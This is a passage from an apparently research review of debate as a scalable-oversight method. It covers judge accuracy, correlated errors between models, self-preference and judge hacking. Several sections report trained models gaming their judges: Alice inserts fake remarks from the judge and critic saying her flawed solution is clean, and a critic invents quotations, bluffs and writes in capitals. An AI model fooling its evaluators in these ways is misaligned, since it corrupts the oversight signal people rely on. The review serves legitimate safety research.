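A further test supports the first condition. The researchers had Qwen3.5-122B, the same size of model as the debaters, judge the same transcripts in place of Qwen3.5-35B. The consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, but the debate score hardly changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to about 3 because the larger judge scored much higher without the critic.

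In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could get almost the same labels by asking it directly. A separate judge is useful when the critic might lie, but this experiment didn't test that case because the critic was free to give its real opinion. The theorems guarantee a result against a dishonest opponent, which is a harder test.

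Later rounds of argument rarely changed the judge's verdict, which was the same in 94% to 99% of cases whether the judge read the full debate or only the proposer's answer and the critic's first statement. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, longer debates can settle harder questions. Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure for labelling answers, with one independent critique and no rebuttals, but leave open whether rebuttals would help in training.

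The gain from debate also depends on the judge's instructions. The researchers originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. When they removed these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did better on consultancy, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. In some of the original transcripts, the judge rejected a correct answer that both the proposer and the critic had endorsed, after inventing a failing test case, often with arithmetic mistakes.

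### Model judges that scored higher than people

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report a result more favourable to model judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false over three rounds, and the judge could question them. Half of the 68 people they recruited held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and vaccines or masks ineffective.

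In 448 debates, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. As judges, GPT-4o without special instructions reached 69.8% and the small Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7%. The researchers also gave GPT-4o personas based on the participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges scored 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't.

The figures compare final accuracy, so they don't show that the model judges gained more from the debates than people did. The debaters also had sources that the judges couldn't see, the condition in which the earlier studies found the clearest benefits. GPT-4o was both the debater and the best-scoring judge, and it may have known many of the answers before the debate began.

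For the debates, Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 people, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well in the consultancy sessions. The human score is therefore probably higher than a random group's would have been, which makes the persona judges' lead more impressive. The selection also means that the researchers' comparison between debate and consultancy involves somewhat different groups, although both began with similar accuracy.

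It is also unclear why a persona should help, especially when half of the personas were sceptics. Carro and colleagues used similar instructions, but their judges ended close to human accuracy, not above it. They suggest that the planted belief may have overridden the model's existing knowledge more strongly in one study than in the other.

For the theorems, the model's agreement with people matters as much as its accuracy. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges the claims that people had judged, under the same procedure. The plain model agreed with the person in 67.9% of debates and the persona version in 66.1%. Given their accuracies, a person and the model would agree about 58% of the time for the plain version and 61% for the persona version even if their mistakes were unrelated. The personas thus made GPT-4o more accurate without making its verdicts after a debate more like people's.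 In the notation of the theorems, J may have moved closer to the truth but not to H.

### Rhetoric moves human verdicts too

In these studies, people gain from debates more consistently than models do, but rhetoric can mislead people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote the arguments of one side, sometimes the correct one and sometimes the wrong one, using one of four tactics: returning to an early fact as the reference point for everything else, adding length, using professional-sounding jargon, or committing logical fallacies.

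Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. Compared with a neutral debate, the tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

The 8.6-point figure is probably higher than the average effect of these tactics, because Liu and colleagues used only debates in which the tactics had already worked on a model. Before the study, they showed every rewritten debate to six model judges. They kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction, and otherwise generated a new version. Because of this selection, we also can't use the figure to judge whether people are easier to manipulate than models.

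The results from the six models still show how much presentation can change a verdict. In the story about a stolen diamond necklace, two of the six named the culprit after the neutral debate. In the manipulated versions, between none and five did, depending on which side used which tactic. Some of these manipulations also swayed people, which suggests that people and models share weaknesses as judges, though the study did not include tactics that had failed on the models for comparison.

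Speaking order seemed to matter for people, as it did for the small models. People named the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side, which accused the culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, with the truthful side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. With only four stories, the two in which it spoke first may have been easier to solve.

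Participants in the study gave no verdict before the debate, so the results don't contradict the finding that debates help people. They do suggest that judges differ in what they attend to. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The 30% of participants who correctly identified which side was using a tactic sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. These are correlations, and careful readers may do better for other reasons. Liu and colleagues propose testing whether judges improve when they have to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before deciding. Judges would then answer narrower questions, though these would still be much broader than the leaf questions in the proofs.

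## Does it matter that the judge and the debaters come from the same family of models?

Debate experiments often use a judge from the debaters' own model family. In each of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, for example, the same developer had made the debaters and the judge. Debate helped in three of those pairings, so a related judge can benefit from it. But they didn't test an unrelated judge, so we can't tell whether one would have gained more.

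If the judge and the debaters come from the same family of models, they may make the same mistakes, the judge may prefer text that resembles its own, and the debaters may find the judge easy to predict. Predictability does not weaken the proofs, because they already allow for a dishonest debater who knows every answer the judge would give.

The recursive protocols require every accepted split of a claim to lead to the same answer. A judge's preference for familiar text can break this condition, because the judge might accept a point written in one style and reject the same point written in another.

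The theorems still hold when the critic and the judge share a mistake, but the critic never objects to that mistake, so a wrong result can go unnoticed. Shared mistakes are therefore the most serious of the three effects for anyone relying on a debate's outcome.

### Flaws that both models miss

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 flawed answers on its own and misses the flaw in 100 of them. A critic then reads the same answers and also misses 10% of the flaws. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the judge's, it misses 10 of the judge's 100 and points out the other 90. If the judge accepts every valid flaw the critic points out, only 1% of the flaws go undetected.

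Now suppose the critic still misses 10% of all flaws, but 60 of the flaws it misses are among the 100 that the judge misses. The critic can then point out only 40 of the flaws the judge overlooked, less than half as many as before, so 6% of all flaws escape both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases where both are wrong is

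p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both error rates are 10%, this equals 1% + ρ × 9%. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation ρ is 0 and 1% of flaws escape. In the example, 6% escape, so ρ is about 0.56. If the two models missed exactly the same flaws, ρ would be 1 and 10% would escape.

These figures assume that the judge accepts that a flaw is real when the critic points it out. That is reasonable if the judge overlooked the flaw, such as an arithmetic slip in a long solution, but less so if the judge has a mistaken belief, like the one about renewal clauses in the contract example. The table shows how the share of flaws that escape depends on the judge's response.

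| What the judge does with the critic's objections | Critic's misses unrelated to the judge's | Critic misses 60% of what the judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every valid one | 1% | 6% |
| Rejects half of those about flaws it had missed | 5.5% | 8% |
| Ignores them all | 10% | 10% |
| Copies the critic's verdict without checking | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, a critic with unrelated errors still helps more, but its advantage shrinks from 5 points to 2.5. In the last row, the judge stops catching the flaws it would have found alone, so the critic's error rate determines the result. Debate can help such a judge only if the critic is more accurate than the judge. Two of the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested shifted toward this behavior.

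### How often models share mistakes

The largest study of shared mistakes is Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

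On HELM, average agreement was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42% compared with 13%. Agreement can be even higher in specialist subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

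The 60% on HELM is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the 60% in the example above is how often the critic is wrong when the judge is. If the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", two models that are both wrong always agree. The leaderboard figures still suggest that many errors have a common cause, such as a misconception in the training data or a tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer key might also contribute to the agreement, because two models that give the right answer to a mislabelled question count as sharing a mistake.

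Kim and colleagues then tested which features of a pair of models predict agreement when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. They estimate that when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of agreement is about 13 points higher than that of two average models. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. One from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

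Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. In the example where 6% of flaws escape, the judge and the critic give the same verdict on 92% of the flaws. They would do so on 82% by chance, so the score is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56.

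Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had higher similarity scores on both benchmarks, even after the correction for chance. Only a small part of the trend came from harder questions. If the trend continues, choosing a judge from another developer will offer less and less protection. But both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and tested them on multiple-choice questions instead of arguments.

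More recent judges also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. In the example with 10% error rates, about 4.5% of flaws would escape at a correlation of 0.39. The example's 6% is therefore near the high end of the range these correlations imply, but the 1% for unrelated errors is far too low.

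### Does a judge from another family help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, the largest with 405 billion parameters, to see how often two models would accept the same false claim. To compare families, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations.

With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within them. Some of the models without relatives in the study were less accurate than average, which cancelled out part of the benefit of pairing models from different families.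 Excluding families with only one model, the share for the second type of probe was 8.4% both within and across families.

The formula shows why the benefit is small. With error rates of 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of flaws that escape from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the unrelated critic missed 20% of flaws instead of 10%, 5.1% would escape, more than with the related critic. A developer who can choose only one critic should compare accuracy as well as family. In the study, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than knowing which families its models come from.

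*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit from using a checker from a different family. Models checked solutions to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, written either by themselves or by other models. The study measured how much more often accepted solutions were right than solutions overall. If 60% of all solutions are right but 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different family, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own work.

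Strong models were also more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. This may be partly because many recent models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models but in 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A second check by the same model may then find little that the first one missed.

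Gorbett and colleagues gave both models the same fixed claims, whereas Lu and colleagues had one model judge reasoning that another had written, which is closer to debate. A wrong solution contains mistakes its author didn't notice, and a judge from the same family is likely to miss some of them too. So a judge from another family probably helps more in a debate than the results for fixed claims suggest, if it is about as accurate as a related one.

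### Preference for familiar text

A judge may also favour text from a related model for reasons other than shared mistakes. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

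All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For answers from the judge's family, including its own, the average was 1.27 places. On a subset of the questions, revealing which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so the models were probably responding to the content or style of the answers.

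Content and style are hard to separate here. If a model believes that one drug is the best treatment, it will recommend that drug in its own answer and rank other answers that recommend it highly. The belief may be right, but we can't tell from this study because the doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. Part of the apparent favouritism could therefore come from shared beliefs, some of which may be correct.

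In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges favour answers from their own family. Judges from four older open-weight families compared pairs of answers, and none judged its own text. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other judges, 6.7 on average. The difference remained after controls for answer quality, which included human ratings for some of the answers.

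Familiarity statistically explains much of the judges' preference for answers from their own family of models. On average, the judges assigned each token in those answers about twice the probability they assigned to a token in an unrelated model's answer. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to their statistical model, the estimated family effect fell by 61%, though they don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference. The order of the answers was a larger problem, since swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

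Other studies found no clear favouritism. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), but they all strongly preferred text written by models in general. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also reports no family preference among answers from three models, after using human scores to adjust for differences in quality.

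The human and model versions of each product description were based on the same information about the same item, which left little room for disagreement about facts. This may be why favouritism was weaker for product descriptions than in the medical rankings. The models tested on product descriptions were also older, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

When both debaters are copies of one model, a judge's preference for that model's style gives neither side an initial advantage, but it may still help the side whose argument sounds more familiar. If the debaters come from different families and the judge is related to one of them, a difference like the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues measured could decide close debates.

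### Training against judges from several families

The studies above did not train models to satisfy a judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models against judges from several families, but without debate. One model wrote answers to school mathematics problems, and a frozen judge decided whether they looked correct.

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After training on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of a set of test problems. Wang then trained them by reinforcement learning for 150 to 250 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, and the training increased the probability of answers that the judge scored highly. The judge saw the problem and the answer but not the correct solution. Its score depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the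 final answer was correct. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge in 42 runs.

For each combination, Wang set a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers. If the judge accepts a share F₀ of wrong answers at the start and a share F later, the measure of judge hacking is (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀). This is 0 if the share hasn't changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. Wang called its average over steps 101 to 150 the plateau.

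The table shows the results for the smaller Qwen model. Initial accuracy is the probability, before reinforcement learning, that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
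| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |

Training made answers more convincing without making them noticeably more accurate. Average accuracy on the test problems rose by at most four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. With the OLMo-2 1B judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept nearly all of its answers. When Wang rewarded right answers directly, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their scores. The smaller model did not detectably improve even with the correct reward.

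Most of the answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions in fluent prose. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted this answer.

Wang designed the study to test whether judge hacking depends on the judge itself or on how much more capable the judge is than the model in training. The capability gap was wider between the 0.5B model and the 3B Qwen judge than between the 1.5B model and the 7B judge. If the gap determined the speed of hacking, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long as the 7B judge, but training fooled it halfway, to a value of 0.5, about 3.5 times sooner. Judges that were more accurate at the start tended to be hacked less deeply. Over all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between initial accuracy and plateau was −0.69 (95% confidence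 interval −0.94 to −0.14), although Wang notes that 12 combinations are too few to separate accuracy from the capability gap statistically.

Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge, which comes from the same family as the model in training, was fooled least. Its plateau was 0.37, compared with 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. The Qwen judge was also the most accurate of the three at the start, and more accurate judges generally held up better, so this result doesn't show that shared lineage is harmless. The Qwen judge might have done even better against an unrelated model, but Wang trained only Qwen models, so no judge was tested against both a related and an unrelated model.

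Comparing judges of similar accuracy doesn't settle the question either. The Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B judges started at almost the same accuracy, and the related judge was fooled more, at 0.82 compared with 0.67. But the unrelated OLMo-2 7B judge was only slightly less accurate than either and reached 0.85. These judges differ in size and training as well as family, and any of these differences could matter.

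Wang also showed the Llama 3.2 3B judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, with hacking scores of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two models being trained. The answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of those from the 7B judge were correct and the scoring program had misread them. An unrelated second judge would therefore have caught many but not all of these wrong answers.

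### Separating lineage from accuracy

To separate the effect of shared lineage from that of judge accuracy, researchers would need to train models from at least two families against judges from the same families. Suppose a Qwen model and a Llama model are each trained against a Qwen judge and a Llama judge. If each judge's plateau is 0.5 against the model from its own family and 0.4 against the other, shared lineage raises the plateau by 0.1. A more accurate judge would have lower plateaus against both models, so a difference in accuracy between the judges would not distort the comparison.

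The two judges should still be about equally accurate, so that neither is fooled almost completely by both models. Researchers should measure that accuracy on answers from a third family. Wang measured it on the answers of the model in training, which is a sensible way to predict hacking but would hide part of the effect here. If a Qwen judge overlooks typical Qwen mistakes, it will be less accurate on Qwen answers, and matching the judges on those answers would remove the difference the experiment is meant to detect.

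For debate, the experiment would also need critics from both families, with every combination of critic, judge and model in training tested. Researchers could then separately count the flaws that neither the critic nor the judge finds and the flaws that the critic points out but the judge rejects. A critic from another family could reduce the first number, but the second depends on whether the critic's argument changes the judge's verdict.

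Wang's study took about 67 hours of computing on A100 chips, so a crossed experiment with equally small models would also need little computing time. Larger models that reason before giving a verdict might behave differently, since all of Wang's judges answered with a single word.

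## What happens when debaters are trained to win over a model judge?

An untrained debater exploits a judge's errors only by chance, but training makes whatever wins more frequent, including arguments that exploit those errors. Suppose 1% of a model's wrong answers would fool the judge. If the model writes a hundred wrong answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the chance of fooling the judge rises from 1% to 63%. Reinforcement learning increases the risk further, because a model that finds a trick on one problem can reuse it on others.

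When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters in 2024, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. But they assigned each debater an answer to defend, and half the time that answer was wrong. So their experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own, which is the purpose of the method.

### Training against a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first evidence that debate training reduces judge hacking. They used mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The researchers knew the correct answers but kept them out of debate training and used them only to measure the results. Each debate had three steps:

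1. Alice receives a problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all of this and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does so eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour. Bob gets the rest, so if six of the eight favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and he receives 0.25.

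Kenton and colleagues trained a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both roles, Alice and Bob, while keeping the smaller Flash Lite judge frozen. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer, and Bob's purpose is to make the training signal more accurate.

They compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the first, a single-player baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. In the second, a program checked her final answer against the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on how well training with a judge can work.

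| Training method | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single player | Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Debate | Judge, after a critique | 74.7% | Holds |
| Verifiable rewards | Answer checker | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer checker (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). The estimated probability that debate has a higher peak than the baseline is 99.87%, but the researchers acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs with different settings, and had only one run with the answer checker.

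The last column of the table matters more than the difference between the peaks. On tasks where debate would be useful, nobody has the correct answers, so a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Comparing peaks favors the baseline because it measures the baseline as if training had stopped at the best moment.

The baseline may have declined faster partly because debate trained more slowly. For stability, the researchers cut the learning rate in debate to a quarter and used only half of each training batch to improve Alice's solutions. Slower training could delay judge hacking even if the critic contributed nothing, but it doesn't easily explain why debate reached a higher peak.

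### Measuring how far the judge has been fooled

A rising reward can mean that Alice solves more problems or that she has become better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The formula is

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

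where TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects.

The next table uses invented figures to show how the measure behaves. Alice gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right in every row.

| State of the judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
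|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 630 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Alice has learned to fool it | 690 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Bob has learned to fool it | 350 of 700 | 10 of 300 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The MCC falls when either debater exploits the judge, but Alice's reward rises when she does it and drops when Bob does. Loosely speaking, soundness fails in the first case and completeness fails in the second.

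A falling MCC alone does not prove hacking, because as Alice improves, her remaining mistakes may be subtler and harder for any judge to spot. But harder mistakes alone would not explain the baseline, where the judge's correlation with the truth and Alice's accuracy both fell while her reward kept rising.

### What the single player learned

Trained without an opponent, Alice began to include remarks in her solutions written as if by the judge or Bob, who took no part in this baseline. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and called some problems flawed.

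One of the published examples concerns a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile over the day, in order. At lunch, letter 8 has been typed, and the question is in how many different orders the remaining letters could be typed in the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first, which gives 128 orders. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 in the morning, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed. After her calculation, Alice added a passage in which Bob finds no flaws and the judge calls the logic clean. The real judge repeated her reasoning step by step, including the false assumption, and accepted her answer.

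The judge's behaviour also changed. Over the course of training, its replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and its checks became more superficial. Its weights stayed the same while the solutions it read changed. A frozen judge is a fixed function, as the theorems require, but how carefully it reasons can still depend on the text it receives. A developer who tested this judge on ordinary solutions before training would have overestimated how carefully it checked solutions later.

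Such tricks also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained with the answer checker did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The model trained with the judge showed a smaller difference in reward. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on all the others.

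Other experiments without an opponent had similar results. Wang's small models learned to convince their judges without solving noticeably more problems. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes the same outcome for self-play against a judge that doesn't see the correct answer. When the reward instead came from an exact match with the correct answer, approval did not become inflated, so the judge's errors caused the inflation. Requiring unanimous agreement from a panel of three model families gave limited protection, since the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that had fooled the original judge. Training directly against the panel did not help.

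Kenton and colleagues tried two other remedies that need no critic. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and Alice learned to exploit this even faster than in the baseline. In the other, she had to write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check. Accuracy reached a lower peak and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format hindered her reasoning.

### What changed when Bob could object

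With a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer. Late in training, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but she did not learn to impersonate the judge, as happened in the baseline. The judge kept working through her solutions step by step.

Some of Bob's critiques were the kind the method is meant to produce. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She correctly showed that a quantity could not go below a limit, then assumed it could reach that limit, and got an answer of about 15.86. Bob objected in fewer than 100 words that the quantity could not reach the limit, because an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one at that value. The judge confirmed this and ruled against Alice. The true minimum is about 15.97, so a judge who checked only whether her answer looked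 plausible would have had little reason to reject it.

Bob also learned less useful habits. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. Instead, he pointed out steps she had skipped and raised quibbles, for instance about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won him a few of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority.

The researchers instructed Bob in some runs to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions, and in others to present the strongest case against Alice. He behaved the same way under both instructions because he was rewarded only when the judge ruled against her. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob's intended role to that of a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They would still regard the protocol as working correctly if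 Bob lied, so long as Alice's first answers improved.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed that users could trust a trained system's answer if the opponent, Bob, raised no objection, but users don't get that signal when Bob objects to nearly everything.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depend on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer. The judge tended to favour longer critiques, so Bob soon won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed.

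Alice's accuracy suffers here because she learns from differences in reward. If the judge accepts 90% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones, being right earns her 0.7 more on average. If Bob can persuade the judge to reject everything, right and wrong answers both earn nothing, so the reward no longer trains her to prefer right answers.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. They point out that Bob has a structural advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes his critique, while her solution has to withstand whatever he might write. Even at 150 words, he used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

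The limit applies only to what the judge sees, so Bob can reason privately at any length. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit that prevents empty rhetoric may also keep Bob from making a valid objection.

In doubly-efficient debate, a word limit would barely restrict the critic, since identifying one step in a million takes 20 bits. The verifier checks only that step, whereas Kenton and colleagues' judge decides about the whole answer, so Bob has a chance to persuade it.

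### A weaker judge

The researchers tested whether debate still works with a less capable judge by stopping the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. These restrictions made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. They also tested a longer debate, in which Alice could answer Bob's critique.

Hacking was faster with this judge. In the single-player version, Alice again impersonated the judge, for example by writing that the judge was convinced. In the version with one critique, Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and wrote in capitals, and this easily swayed the judge. His valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes.

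The rebuttal restored much of the judge's lost accuracy, bringing it close to the level the normal judge had reached with a single critique, and the judge again took mathematical details into account. Its correlation with the truth started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, since one critique was already enough to keep its verdicts stable.

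Elasky and colleagues found that untrained debate helps only if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. The weakened judge seems to have lost that ability, and Alice did some of the checking in her rebuttal. In one published case, Bob vaguely told the judge to look closely at a piece of calculus. Alice explained why it was correct, and the judge correctly accepted her solution. But she also learned to write in capitals and accuse Bob, so the extra turn improved the verdicts without making the debate more honest.

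### Rising accuracy with a misled judge

At about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, using a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters for both debaters and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They found a different combination of results, in which answers became more accurate but judge hacking got worse. Accuracy under debate ended between the single-player baseline and training with correct answers, as it did in Google DeepMind's study.

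In the longer of their two debates, the critic also spoke last. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected correct answers more and more often. Sometimes the critic first agreed that a solution was correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. When the researchers used the debaters' own model as the judge, the same trend appeared more slowly.

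Accuracy can rise under a judge like this because training only requires right answers to get more reward on average than wrong ones. If a critic has driven the judge to accept just 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a right answer still gets four times as much reward on average. The judge's verdicts may therefore be a poor guide to any single answer and still move the model towards better answers overall. But there is less margin for error, and if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, training no longer favours right answers.

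Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results partly to the problems, most of which the Qwen model could already solve. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. The critics could also write more than Bob's limit allowed him. The two experiments differ in models, problems, turn order and length limits, so we can't tell from them which of these kept Bob under control. The results from Wells and colleagues also come from a single random seed.

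### Does the critic need training?

Debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, relies on both debaters improving together. At first Alice only has to beat a weak Bob, but as she improves, Bob has to improve too. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tested how much of the benefit comes from the critic's improvement.

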